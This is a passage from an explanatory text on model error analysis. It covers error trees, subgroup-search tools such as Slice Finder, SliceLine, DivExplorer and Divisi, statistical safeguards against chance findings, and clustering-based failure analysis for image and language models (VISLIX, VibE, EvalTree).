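$$e_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(x_i) \neq y_i \\ 0 & \text{if } F(x_i) = y_i \end{cases}$$

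In the general formula for a surrogate, $e$ replaces the model's prediction $h$. The program that grows the tree or searches for rules can stay the same.

This change would have exposed the self-employed applicants whom HSR left inside a broad rule in the earlier example. The model predicted repayment for nearly everyone covered by that rule, so splitting them by type of employment did little to help a surrogate imitate the model. For a program fitted to the errors, the same split separates a group with a 50% error rate from one with a 5% error rate.

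### Growing and reading an error tree

An error tree is a decision tree fitted to the right and wrong marks. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, choose each split by mutual information, which measures how much a condition reduces uncertainty about whether the model is wrong:

$$I = H(p) - \sum_{v} \frac{|S_v|}{|S|}\, H(p_v) \qquad \text{with } H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

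Here $p$ is the error rate in the group $S$ before the split, and $p_v$ is the error rate in each part $S_v$ after it. $H$ is zero when the model is always right or always wrong in a group, and reaches its maximum of 1 when the model is wrong half the time.

Suppose a loan model makes 100 errors on 1,000 held-out applicants, so $H$ starts at 0.469. A split by length of employment puts 50 errors among 200 people with short employment and 50 among the other 800, which lowers the average $H$ to 0.432. A split by earlier default puts 36 errors among 300 people and 64 among 700, and the average only falls to 0.468. The program therefore splits on employment first, then repeats the comparison inside each branch. Here it goes on to split the people with short employment by savings:

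| Node | Cases | Errors | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| Short employment | 200 | 50 | 25% | 50% |
| Short employment, low savings | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25% |
| Short employment, higher savings | 150 | 25 | 17% | 25% |
| Longer employment | 800 | 50 | 6% | 50% |

The node with 50 cases has an error rate of 50%, five times the overall rate. It contains a quarter of all the errors, a share called its error coverage. Correcting every mistake in the node would raise the model's accuracy from 90% to 92.5%.

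An analyst needs both the error rate and the error coverage. "Longer employment" has an error coverage of 50% only because it contains 80% of the applicants, and the model does better there than elsewhere. A node with five cases and four errors would have an error rate of 80%, but fixing those errors would hardly reduce the total. The tree's own predictions are less useful than these rates. When the model is right 90% of the time, a tree that marks every case "model right" is 90% accurate but finds no region where the model fails.

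### Pandora: where an image-captioning system fails

Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz built Pandora, a set of methods for analysing systems that combine several models. They tried it on a program that writes captions for photographs in three steps. A visual detector lists words for what it recognises, a language model without access to the image turns the words into 500 possible captions, and a third model picks the best one.

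Paid online workers judged whether the captions for 1,000 images would be satisfactory descriptions for a visually impaired person, and they accepted 57.8% of them. An unsatisfactory caption counts as an error here, although the judgment is subjective, and individual workers agreed with the majority only 84% of the time.

Pandora groups the images into topics by the objects in them, then fits a separate tree to each topic. A tree's conditions can describe an image's content or the state of the system's components, such as the detector's confidence. The data for these conditions can come from the system or from the workers, so a tree can use information that the system didn't have.

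Workers accepted every caption for pictures of vegetables, 80% for baseball and 59% for kitchens. In the kitchen tree, captions often failed when someone in the picture was standing. Nushi and colleagues looked at these images and found that people preferred captions that named a more specific activity, such as cooking. In a baseball tree built from the words the detector produced, the caption was usually wrong when the detector had also detected a kite. The word "cat" was another warning sign. The detector detected cats in 20% of the images but only 3.8% contained one, so at least four in five of its cat detections were wrong.

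Nushi and colleagues also tested how well the trees predict satisfaction for images left out of their training. With data from the workers, the results were:

| Trees | Conditions about content | Conditions about components |
|---|---|---|
| One tree for all images | 59.7% | 71.1% |
| A separate tree for each topic | 75.6% | 74.7% |

The single tree about content learned very little, because always predicting "satisfactory" would be right for 57.8% of images. Separate trees for each topic do much better, but part of their advantage comes from dividing the images by topic. Across the ten of 30 topics for which Nushi and colleagues give figures, always predicting the topic's more common verdict would be right 71% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the trees about content and 80% for the trees about components. The splits within the trees add roughly ten percentage points. Each topic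 has only about 33 images on average, so some leaves must describe only a handful.

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), a later paper on gathering error reports from users, judges Pandora effective for finding features that predict failure and notes that Pandora depends on the clustering step to form meaningful groups.

Nushi and colleagues warn that such trees are not unique. Once a tree has split on one feature, it tends to leave out others that are correlated with it. If applicants with short employment are mostly young, an error tree that splits on employment length may never split on age, and a reader could wrongly conclude that age is unrelated to the errors. Pandora therefore also ranks every feature by its mutual information with failure. The analyst can remove a feature and grow the tree again to see what replaces it.

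### The error tree in Microsoft's dashboard

Microsoft, where Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz worked, later offered error trees as a general tool in its Error Analysis toolkit, which was new when Synced (2021) reported on it in February 2021. The tool is now part of the company's Responsible AI dashboard. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* explains that a darker red node has a higher error rate, a fuller node has higher error coverage, and a thicker line into a node means more cases. In the loan example, the node with 50 cases would be dark red and a quarter full, with a thin line leading to it.

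The dashboard also has a heatmap that shows the error rate for each combination of values of one or two features the analyst chooses. The analyst can use it to check a feature that the tree has left out, but has to suspect that feature first.

In mid-2026, Microsoft's documentation still described both displays. Other companies offer the same kind of analysis. The tutorial *Error analysis* runs the toolbox on Alibaba Cloud's platform, using census data as the example. Dataiku's *Model error analysis* describes an error tree that shows each node's share of the total error.

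### What one tree misses

An error tree has the right target, the model's errors, but it is as rigid as a surrogate tree. Every case ends up in exactly one leaf. Chung and colleagues point out that when two failure regions overlap, the tree can therefore find at most one of them intact. They also note that once the tree has made its first split on one feature, it can hardly find groups defined by a different feature alone.

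In their census example, they looked for the five most important failure regions with an error tree and with a search that allows overlap. Both ranked married people first, a group of 14,065 cases. The overlapping search found four more groups with a single condition each, such as "husband" and "capital gain of $3,103". The tree's other four groups each needed at least four conditions, and two of them contained only seven and five people.

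The overlapping list also has a weakness, because three of its five findings probably amount to one. Its second and third groups, husbands and wives, total 13,869 people, and presumably almost all of them are already in the group of married people.

A tree can also miss a region that depends on two features together. Suppose 1,000 applicants divide evenly into four groups by age and income. The model makes 50 errors on young people with a high income, 50 on older people with a low income, and none on the rest:

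| | Low income | High income | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0 of 250 | 50 of 250 | 50 of 500 |
| Older | 50 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 50 of 500 |
| Both | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 100 of 1,000 |

Each age group and each income group has an error rate of 10%, but two of the four combinations of age and income have an error rate of 20%. A split on either feature alone has a mutual information of zero, so a greedy program, which scores one split at a time, has no basis for choosing it. Errors rarely cancel completely in practice, but partial cancellation can also make a useful first split score lower than an irrelevant one.

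### Slice Finder, SliceLine and DivExplorer

The alternative is to examine combinations of conditions and let the subgroups overlap. Slice Finder, by Chung and colleagues, starts with all single conditions and checks whether the model's loss is clearly higher inside each group than outside it. It adds a second condition to the groups where the loss isn't clearly higher, and so on, until it has found as many failing groups as the user asked for. It doesn't search inside a group it has already reported, which keeps the list short. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) object in *SliceLine* that skipping these subgroups can hide the worst ones. HSR has the same problem when it stops at the first suitable node.

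SliceLine instead gives every subgroup a score that balances its error rate against its size:

$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

$\bar e_S$ is the error rate in the subgroup, $\bar e$ the overall error rate and $n$ the number of cases. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, "short employment" from the error tree scores 0.4 and the narrower group of 50 scores −0.6. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, they score 1.2 and 2.9, so $\alpha$ determines which of the two the analyst sees first. Sagadeeva and Boehm list 0.5 in their outline of the algorithm, but at that value no subgroup can score above zero, because a subgroup can't contain more errors than the whole dataset. SliceLine reports only subgroups with positive scores, so the analyst has to set $\alpha$ higher.

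The search is exact, so it always returns the highest-scoring subgroups. It can still skip most combinations, because adding a condition never increases the number of cases or errors in a group. If a group is too small or has too few errors to reach the list, no narrower group inside it can reach the list either. The Sliceline library for Python needs only a table of features and a list of the model's errors.

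*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) introduces DivExplorer, which measures divergence, the difference between the model's behaviour in a subgroup and in the whole data set. DivExplorer finds subgroups by frequent pattern mining, which lists every combination of conditions that enough cases share. It then divides a subgroup's divergence among its conditions with Shapley values, which average each condition's effect over all possible orders of adding the conditions.

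In the loan example, the error rate for short employment and low savings is 40 points above the overall rate. Suppose low savings alone raise the error rate by 5 points and short employment alone raises it by 15. Short employment then adds 15 points if it is counted first and 35 if it is counted second. Its share is the average, 25 points, and the other 15 go to low savings. The DivExplorer package can also drop a subgroup when a shorter rule has nearly the same divergence. Wu reproduced the paper's results with some help from Pastor and colleagues.

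### How Divisi searches

Divisi is an interactive tool that runs inside a computational notebook, a document where data scientists write and run code. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) wanted its search to be fast enough for an analyst to repeat many times with different goals. Exhaustive searches become slow when there are many features. With 100 features of two values each, there are 1.3 million possible rules with up to three conditions, and with 2,000 there are more than 10 billion.

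Divisi avoids scoring most possible rules by considering only those that match at least one row in a random sample, which has 100 rows by default. For each sampled row, it scores every one-condition rule that the row satisfies and keeps the best 50 under each ranking criterion. It adds a second condition to these, keeps the best 50 again, and adds a third. It discards rules that match less than 1% of the data. With 2,000 features, this comes to at most about 20 million rules per criterion instead of 10 billion.

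The search can find a subgroup only if one of the sampled rows belongs to it. For a subgroup that makes up a share $p$ of the rows, the probability is

$$1 - (1-p)^{100}$$

The search's chance of starting inside a group is 99.4% if the group has 5% of the data but only 63% if it has 1%. The analyst can improve the odds by sampling only from cases the model got wrong. A group with 1% of the cases and five times the average error rate holds 5% of the errors, so this raises its chance from 63% to 99.4%. These probabilities don't depend on how many rows the data set has.

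Because Divisi keeps only 50 rules at each step, it can miss a combination of conditions much as an error tree does. In the example with age and income, neither condition looked bad alone. Divisi would still extend both if there were only a dozen features, but with 2,000, neither might be among the 50 rules it keeps.

Sivaraman and colleagues compared Divisi with two exhaustive methods, one similar to Slice Finder and one based on DivExplorer. Divisi took about as long as the method similar to Slice Finder on census data with 12 features and airline data with 22. On 200,000 restaurant and shop reviews with 2,000 word features, Divisi was up to 100 times faster than that method, and the one based on DivExplorer needed too much memory to run. Divisi found more of the subgroups that the exhaustive methods listed when it sampled more rows and when the minimum subgroup size was larger.

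### Ranking, editing and the Subgroup Map

A table lists the results, with one rule per row. The analyst can rank the rules by several weighted criteria at once, and the order updates immediately when a weight changes. The criteria include the group's error rate, its share of all errors, its size and the simplicity of the rule. Another criterion, the interaction effect, is the group's error rate divided by the highest error rate among the broader groups formed by dropping some or all of its conditions. For short employment and low savings, this is 50% divided by 25%, or 2. A value close to 1 means that at least one condition adds almost nothing to the error rate.

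The model had an overall error rate of 11.6% on the census data. The first rule in the table covered married people with no capital gains or losses, who made up 38% of the data. The model's error rate for this group was 25.3%. By these figures, the group accounted for about 83% of all the errors, and the error rate for everyone else was only about 3%.

The analyst can click on a condition to switch it off and see how the numbers change. Sivaraman and colleagues did this with prompts for language models, looking for cases where both of two responses were unsafe. This happened for 84% of prompts that mentioned law enforcement and laws, 80% of those that mentioned law enforcement, with or without laws, and 52% of those that mentioned laws. Mentioning law enforcement therefore explained nearly all of the effect.

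The Subgroup Map is meant to reveal duplicate subgroups, such as married people, husbands and wives in the Slice Finder results. It is a scatter plot that places similar cases close together and merges neighbours into bubbles. Filled bubbles contain the model's errors. Coloured borders show which of the selected subgroups each bubble belongs to, so two subgroups that describe the same people colour the same bubbles. Filled bubbles without a coloured border are errors that no selected subgroup covers, and the analyst can draw a line around them and search within that area.

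### Thirteen data scientists look for errors

Sivaraman and colleagues watched 13 data scientists think aloud while using Divisi for about an hour each. The data came from a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. In the first task, participants looked for groups of dissatisfied customers. In the second, they looked for groups in which a classifier with a 4.8% error rate often mispredicted satisfaction, and prepared their findings for managers at the airline.

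Eight participants noticed that the model made more errors on passengers outside the airline's loyalty programme, and seven noticed the same for passengers who gave several neutral ratings. Over the two tasks, eleven ranked subgroups by how common the outcome was in each, and seven also considered what share of all such outcomes each subgroup contained. Nine used the map, six of them to remove subgroups that covered much the same people. One said that without the map they would have thought their subgroups were representative, but with it they saw that many errors fell outside them.

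SuRE only partly supports questions about what leads to errors, and the bank practitioners asked few of them. In this study, the task required such questions, and the tool could rank groups by error rate. All the participants quickly reached some conclusion about where the classifier failed.

It is harder to judge whether the conclusions were right. Sivaraman and colleagues planted no known fault, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare Divisi with another way of working. The eight people who named the loyalty programme were all reading results from the same algorithm, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Six participants scanned the table for features that appeared often. This can mislead because a single failure region can fill twenty rows with slightly different rules, making its features seem more important than those of a region that appears once.

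Five participants wondered whether the patterns they saw were due to chance or to misleading correlations, and one suggested that Divisi measure statistical significance.

### Twenty-five bad subgroups by luck

They had good reason to wonder. Suppose a search examines 1,000 subgroups of 50 cases, and the model's true error rate is 10% in every one of them. There is no failure region to find. The number of errors in a subgroup still varies, and the probability of ten or more, an observed error rate of at least 20%, is

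$$\sum_{k=10}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{50-k} \approx 0.025$$

About 25 of the 1,000 subgroups will therefore appear to have at least twice the normal error rate. A tool that sorts by error rate will put these at the top.

**Minimum size.** Error rates vary less by chance in larger subgroups. With 100 cases per subgroup, only about two of the 1,000 would reach 20% by luck, and with 200 cases probably none would. Divisi requires 1% of the data by default, and SliceLine requires 1% or 32 cases, whichever is larger. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false findings are unlikely with SliceLine because minimum sizes are usually large, the list is short and people inspect it with the help of statistical tests. That is convincing for a data set of 100,000 cases, where the minimum is 1,000. But with 3,000 cases the minimum is only 32, and about 36 in 1,000 ordinary subgroups of that size would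 show an error rate above 20%. A short list doesn't help, because the subgroups with extreme error rates by luck are the ones that reach it. A high minimum also prevents the tool from reporting a small group, however high its error rate.

The simplest correction for testing many subgroups, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% risk over 1,000 subgroups, each result must have a probability below 0.00005 of arising by chance. A subgroup of 50 then needs 16 errors instead of ten. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but a subgroup of that size with a true error rate of 25% would reach 16 errors only about one time in six.

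Slice Finder uses a less rigid method called alpha-investing. The search starts with a budget of risk, spends some of it on each test and earns some back whenever a test finds a significant result. If $R$ is the number of subgroups it reports and $V$ the number of those that are false, the method keeps

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(V)}{\mathbb{E}(R)} \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, about one in 20 reported subgroups should be false in the long run. Unlike Bonferroni's correction, the method doesn't require the total number of tests in advance, so it suits an analyst who keeps asking for more results. Slice Finder tests simple, large groups first and uses its whole error budget on each test, because it assumes that most real failures turn up early. A failed early test can therefore leave little of the budget for testing narrower groups.

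The analyst can check the subgroups on held-out data by counting the errors again in new labelled cases. Each of the 25 subgroups that reached 20% by luck has only a 2.5% chance of doing so again, so on average fewer than one will. This remedy is easy to explain and works for any measure. However, it needs more labelled cases, and if the supply is fixed, holding some out leaves fewer for the search.

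Divisi splits the data into a discovery set, which it searches for subgroups, and an evaluation set, which it uses to calculate the numbers in the table. However, it also uses the evaluation set when the analyst changes the ranking. An analyst who re-ranks hundreds of subgroups by error rate, edits the top rules and keeps the version with the highest error rate is therefore searching the evaluation set too. A third sample, which the analyst leaves untouched until the rule is final, would solve this.

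Confirming a rule on new data shows only that the error rate is high for the cases it covers, and a correlated feature may still be the real reason. If most people with short employment are young, a rule based on either short employment or youth will be confirmed.

| Tool | Protection against chance findings |
|---|---|
| Pandora | Tests each tree's predictions on images left out of training, but not the error rate of each leaf |
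| Microsoft's error tree | None in the documentation of the display |
| Slice Finder | Minimum effect size, a statistical test and alpha-investing |
| SliceLine | Minimum size |
| DivExplorer | Minimum frequency, as part of frequent pattern mining |
| Divisi | Minimum size, separate discovery and evaluation sets |

*AutoSlicer* (2022), a search method for very large data sets, combines two remedies by requiring a minimum number of cases and a low enough probability of a chance result.

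### Predictions or errors as the target

If an analyst wants to find failure regions and has enough labels, the model's errors are a better target for the rules than its predictions. A search for rules that imitate the model can find a failure region only if the model also treats the people in it differently from other people.

But an error rule shows less than a surrogate rule about how the model decides. The rule "if employment is short and savings are low, the model is wrong half the time" doesn't show whether the model approved people who then defaulted or rejected people who would have repaid. A surrogate rule for the same group does. If the model predicts repayment for everyone in the group, all 25 errors are people who were approved and then defaulted. It therefore works well to find a group with an error rule and then use a surrogate rule to describe what the model predicts there.

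Errors are also scarce. At the airline classifier's error rate, 1,000 labelled cases contain about 48 errors to learn from, while a surrogate can learn from all 1,000 predictions and any number of unlabelled cases. Once analysts have an error rule, though, they can apply it to new people without labels. Nushi and colleagues suggest that people could use the conditions in such rules to decide when to override a system.

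A group can have a high error rate because its labels are wrong, even if the model is sound. To test Slice Finder, Chung and colleagues chose random groups and flipped about half of their labels without changing the model. The search found many of these groups because it compares predictions with labels, and a mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong. A bank that finds a group with many errors should check that group's records before retraining the model.

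An error tree can't find errors in cases where the true label is unknown. For example, a lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have. An error tree grown on the lender's records can find bad loans, but it misses the good customers who were turned away. Surrogate rules can still describe whom the model rejects, and someone who knows lending can then ask whether those rejections make sense.

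## Hierarchies of failures for image and language models

Error trees, Divisi and the surrogate rule tools all need features that a person can understand. "Short employment and low savings", for example, describes an identifiable group of people. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a condition on one of them, such as "pixel 4,017 has a red value above 0.6", doesn't pick out any identifiable group of images. Moving the camera slightly changes most of these numbers without changing what the picture shows.

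Shorter rules don't solve this. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues note that surrogate trees for image networks are too large to read, and that even a modified training method still produced a tree with hundreds of levels. DeforestVis, which they built to avoid long rules, works on tables with two classes and a limited number of meaningful features. They trained 50 surrogates with increasing numbers of one-condition rules. On breast cancer data with nine features, a surrogate with three such rules matched the model on over 97% of the training cases. Three conditions on pixels would be just as short, but nobody could interpret them.

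Text falls between tables and images in difficulty. Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) observe in *VibE* that words, like table columns, carry meaning of their own, and that images are harder. Divisi could build rules from 2,000 words. But the words in a question often don't show what makes it hard for a language model. For example, two problems may both contain "triangle" even though one needs simple arithmetic and the other needs trigonometric identities.

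Newer tools therefore group cases by similarity instead of by conditions. A neural network turns each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar content. A common measure of how close two embeddings $a$ and $b$ are is

$$d(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. A clustering program collects cases with similar embeddings, and a language model then describes each cluster in words.

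### VISLIX: clusters of a detector's mistakes

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to object detectors, models that draw boxes around objects such as cars or dogs in a picture. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The paper's car detector made 752 correct detections and 186 false ones and missed 209 cars, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 78%.

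VISLIX computes two embeddings for each detection and each missed car, one for the box and one for a region twice its size. In one example, the detector mistook three barrels for a car, and only the wider region shows that they are in a motorcycle's sidecar. The program then looks for dense clusters among the mistakes and leaves out isolated ones. It found 13 groups for the car detector, which it listed without a hierarchy. One group consisted mainly of airport scenes, and another of cars on display with their hoods open.

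VISLIX then adds a correct detection to a group if its distance to at least one mistake in the group is less than the average distance from a mistake to its nearest neighbour. Finally, it calculates the group's precision and recall.

This makes the figures hard to compare with the error rate of a subgroup in a table. "Short employment" covers the same people whether the model is right or wrong about them, but VISLIX builds a group starting from the model's mistakes. If those mistakes are nearly identical pictures, the distance limit is very small and few correct detections fall within it. A group of motorcycle scenes had a precision of only 12%. The detector evidently confuses motorcycles with cars, but this way of counting may exaggerate how often.

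VISLIX describes each group using LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and GPT-3.5, a text model. LLaVA first answers set questions about each mistake, such as what the weather is like or whether something blocks the view. GPT-3.5 takes the answers, generates up to ten more questions and writes a short explanation. It then condenses the most typical explanations in the group into a summary of at most 70 words.

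### Does snow confuse the car detector?

Six experts on driver assistance and autonomous driving, none of them involved in building VISLIX, explored the detectors for 30 minutes each. One noticed snow in some of the pictures and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The expert adjusted the search threshold to get a group with 5 false detections and 8 missed cars. VISLIX reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27 for this group, so 3 of 8 detections were correct and 3 of 11 cars were found. The expert concluded that snow cover, branches and poor visibility can affect the detector.

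That is plausible, but the search was not a fair test because it covered only the explanations of mistakes. VISLIX writes none for correct detections, so a snowy picture in which the detector found every car could presumably count only if it resembled one of the mistakes. To test the idea, the expert would have to collect all the snowy pictures and then count the mistakes among them.

The experts also found groups the clustering had missed. On a map of the person detector's mistakes, one expert noticed a dense area that belonged to no group. It contained pictures of people with horses, and the detector's precision on these pictures was 32%.

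Yan and colleagues then used eight groups that the experts had saved to retrain the person detector. They selected training images that resembled each group, either by embedding or by how well they matched the group's written description, and trained for one more round. As a control, they trained for one more round on the original images. The last column combines precision and recall over many confidence thresholds:

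| Extra training | Precision | Recall | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| Original images | 60.7% | 77.8% | 72.7% |
| Images with similar embeddings | 63.0% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Images matching the descriptions | 65.5% | 82.7% | 78.5% |

The descriptions selected training images about as well as the embeddings did, so the words must capture much of what the groups have in common. However, Yan and colleagues measured the gains on the same validation images in which the experts had found the groups. Testing on new images would show whether the gains generalize, and a control with eight randomly chosen groups would show how much the experts' choice contributed.

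### Named concepts or clusters

ConceptSlicer, an earlier tool, uses conditions closer to those in rules for tables. A second model records which objects from a fixed list appear in each picture, giving conditions such as "bus present, car absent". Yan and colleagues ran ConceptSlicer on the same car detector and got nine groups with low accuracy. After they removed inconsistent groups and merged duplicates, three remained, one each for aeroplanes, buses and motorcycles. VISLIX had found all three, as well as groups that ConceptSlicer had no concept for, such as overlapping cars.

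The disadvantage of clusters is that their boundaries are harder to describe. Anyone can check whether a new picture contains a bus, but whether it belongs to a VISLIX group depends on an embedding that people can't interpret.

The choice of embedding also affects which failures appear. Yan and colleagues compared VISLIX with AttributionScanner, whose embeddings emphasise the parts of an image that influenced the model. They applied both tools to the same 1,199 images and the same classifier, which separates land birds from water birds. AttributionScanner found seven groups with an accuracy below 70%, mostly land birds against water backgrounds. VISLIX found five, mostly particular species or settings, and they hardly overlapped with AttributionScanner's seven.

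### VibE: testing a suspected cause

VibE clusters all the images, including those the model handles well, so the analyst can compare each group's average score with the rest of the data. It works with any vision model that has a score for each image. The embeddings come from CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same space, so the analyst can search for images with a phrase. Like VISLIX, VibE produces a flat list of groups.

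A local model writes a caption for each image, and GPT-4o condenses the captions of a group into a summary. To suggest causes of error, GPT-4o also reads the captions of the ten worst and ten best images in the group and proposes ten concepts that fit the worst ones better. If $A$ is the set of worst images, $B$ the set of best ones and $q$ the embedding of a proposed concept, VibE ranks the concepts by a score that amounts to

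$$\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in B} \mathbf{1}\big[d(q,i) > d(q,j)\big]$$

This is the share of pairs in which the bad image is closer to the concept than the good one. A score of 0.5 means the concept doesn't separate bad images from good ones. With only ten images on each side, the best of ten unrelated concepts would typically score about 0.7 by chance, so a high rank is only a reason to look further.

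The analyst can then search the whole data set for the concept and compare the results' average score to those of other groups, using 95% confidence intervals. This search is a better test than the snow search because it includes images the model handled well.

Yuan and colleagues tried VibE with six engineers at a large technology company, two on each of three tasks. One engineer examined YOLO, an object detector, on 4,905 everyday photographs. The group where YOLO drew the worst boxes had 109 pictures, mostly of fruit at markets. The engineer followed a suggestion to search for "fruit in market", and the results included 77 of the 109. These 77 accounted for most of the low scores, and YOLO did not do significantly worse on the other 32 than on the data set as a whole. The pictures showed that much of the fault lay in the labels, which sometimes outlined single bananas and sometimes a whole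 pile.

Another engineer studied a model that generates new views of an object from one picture. The model did worst on containers, and a search for "objects with holes or cutouts" returned few objects from that group. The engineer changed the phrase to "plant container with hole", which returned 22 objects, including the worst in the group. Seven of the 22 belonged to the group, and without them the rest of the group was no longer significantly worse than average. But removing a group's worst members raises the average of the rest whatever those members have in common, and the engineer had adjusted the phrase until it matched them. The 15 objects outside the group would be a better test.

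All six engineers reached some conclusion about where and why their model failed, and five formed ideas from the generated summaries. As in the SuRE and Divisi studies, nobody planted a known fault to check these conclusions against.

A search phrase also expresses less than a rule. Yuan and colleagues found that CLIP handles negation and numbers badly, for instance in "not wearing hat" or "two bananas". Rules for tabular data routinely use both, as in "no earlier default" and "age over 50".

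### EvalTree: a tree of skills

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a hierarchy again, this time for language models. Developers usually report one overall score for each benchmark, a large collection of questions or tasks used to test these models. But on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini was 75.1% accurate on problems about combinations and arrangements and only 49.1% accurate on those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

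EvalTree builds its tree in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini by default, reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase for the skill it requires.
2. A second model turns each phrase into an embedding.
3. A clustering program divides the questions into two to ten groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly. It repeats this inside each group until no division separates the questions well.
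4. Working from the bottom up, GPT-4o mini describes each node by summarising the descriptions of the nodes directly below it.

EvalTree builds the tree before attaching the scores of the model under study, so the same tree can be used for any number of models.

Fidelity measures how well a surrogate rule's predictions agree with what the model does. It does not apply to an EvalTree node, because the node makes no predictions. The node only groups questions and records how many the model got right, which is enough to compute an error rate.

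The tree isn't an error tree either, because the scores don't affect the splits. Suppose a model fails on problems with very large numbers, whatever the topic. In the first step, GPT-4o mini has instructions to leave out the specifics of the question, so the size of the numbers is unlikely to appear in the phrases. The tree would then scatter the failures over algebra, geometry and probability, much as a surrogate tree that splits on income first scatters the self-employed.

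### Selecting the weak nodes

The user sets an accuracy threshold $\tau$, and EvalTree tests whether the model does significantly worse than that. For a node with $n$ questions and $k$ correct answers, the condition is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\tau^{i}(1-\tau)^{n-i} < 0.05$$

With a threshold of 50%, a node with 40 questions passes if the model gets at most 14 (35%) right. A node with 400 questions passes if the model gets at most about 46% right. A node with five questions, the minimum size, passes only if the model gets every one wrong.

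EvalTree reports a node only if the node and all its direct children with at least 20 questions pass its test for low accuracy. Suppose a model solves 48% of 200 algebra problems, with 80% of the 80 on basic operations and 27% of the 120 on abstract algebra. With a threshold of 60%, algebra as a whole passes the test but basic operations don't, so EvalTree moves down and considers abstract algebra instead. HSR would have stopped at the first node that met its limits. EvalTree checks only one level down, so a node it reports can still contain a mixed group deeper in the branch.

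Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests, but suggest allowing for it when choosing the threshold. They checked the nodes on held-out questions by assigning each question to the closest cluster at every level. Accuracy in the weak nodes was generally below the threshold on these questions too, including when the tree was built from MATH and the held-out questions came from another benchmark, CollegeMath.

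### Recovering planted weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues also ran the kind of test that the SuRE and Divisi studies lacked. They wrote down ten weaknesses, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, and simulated the results of a model that had them. If a question required $m$ of the ten skills, the probability of a correct answer was

$$0.7 \times d^{\,m}$$

With $d$ at 0.2, the simulated model solved 70% of questions that needed none of the skills, 14% of those that needed one and 2.8% of those that needed two. Zeng and colleagues repeated the simulation with $d$ at 0.4 and 0.5, values that make the weaknesses harder to detect.

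Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two methods that don't use a tree. TextDiff gives a language model 50 failed and 50 solved questions and asks it to list weaknesses. QualEval sorts all the questions into 20 categories on a single level. They scored each method by how well the questions that fit its reported weaknesses overlapped with those that fit the planted ones. They tried lists of 1 to 20 weaknesses, and at most lengths EvalTree scored higher than the best result of either alternative. It described the weakness with Vieta's formulas almost word for word, while the others reported only general trouble with polynomials or equations.

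This is good evidence that the tree can find weaknesses at different levels of detail. But all ten planted weaknesses were skills, and EvalTree sorts by skill, so the test doesn't show how well it would find other kinds of weakness, such as trouble with large numbers or long questions.

### Training on the weak areas

In the last test, Zeng and colleagues used the weak nodes to choose new training data. GPT-4o mini wrote practice problems and their answers, with each problem aimed at a randomly chosen weakness from the list. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems and DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B on programming problems from DS-1000, a data science benchmark. They trained other copies of the models on the same amount of data, based instead on the weaknesses from TextDiff or QualEval, or on a general description of the benchmark.

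Data based on EvalTree's weaknesses produced the highest accuracy on both benchmarks, averaged over five training runs. On MATH, it raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as data based on the general description. EvalTree's data even did slightly better than problems taken directly from the benchmark questions used to build the tree.

Some of the gain may come from variety rather than from targeting weaknesses, because problems written for many specific skills are probably more varied than problems written for "mathematical reasoning". A comparison with practice problems written for randomly chosen nodes of the same tree would separate the two effects.

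### When the words don't fit the group

In a table, a rule's conditions define its group, so the description always fits. A cluster exists before its description, and the language model that describes it can be wrong. If $S$ is the group and $A$ is the set of all cases that fit the description, two shares matter:

$$\frac{|S \cap A|}{|S|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|S \cap A|}{|A|}$$

For a rule in a table, both are 100%. For a described cluster, either can be low.

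Suppose a model is wrong about 40 of the 100 pictures in a cluster described as "cars in snow". Only 60 of those 100 pictures show snow, and the whole data set has 400 snowy pictures, of which the model gets 60 wrong. A reader would conclude that the model is wrong about 40% of snowy pictures, but the true figure is 15%.

In the VISLIX study, the experts rated whether each explanation was correct for its group. They agreed with 65%, were neutral about 21% and disagreed with 14%. These ratings concern only the pictures in the group, so they are little evidence of whether the description also fits many pictures that the detector gets right.

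According to one wrong explanation, the dog detector mistook towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the detector found only part of the dog or that towels and pillows hid the rest. Most of the individual explanations were sound and mentioned both the partly detected dog and the towels around it, but GPT-3.5 seems to have connected the two wrongly when it summarised the explanations. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and VISLIX lets users replace the models and edit the explanations.

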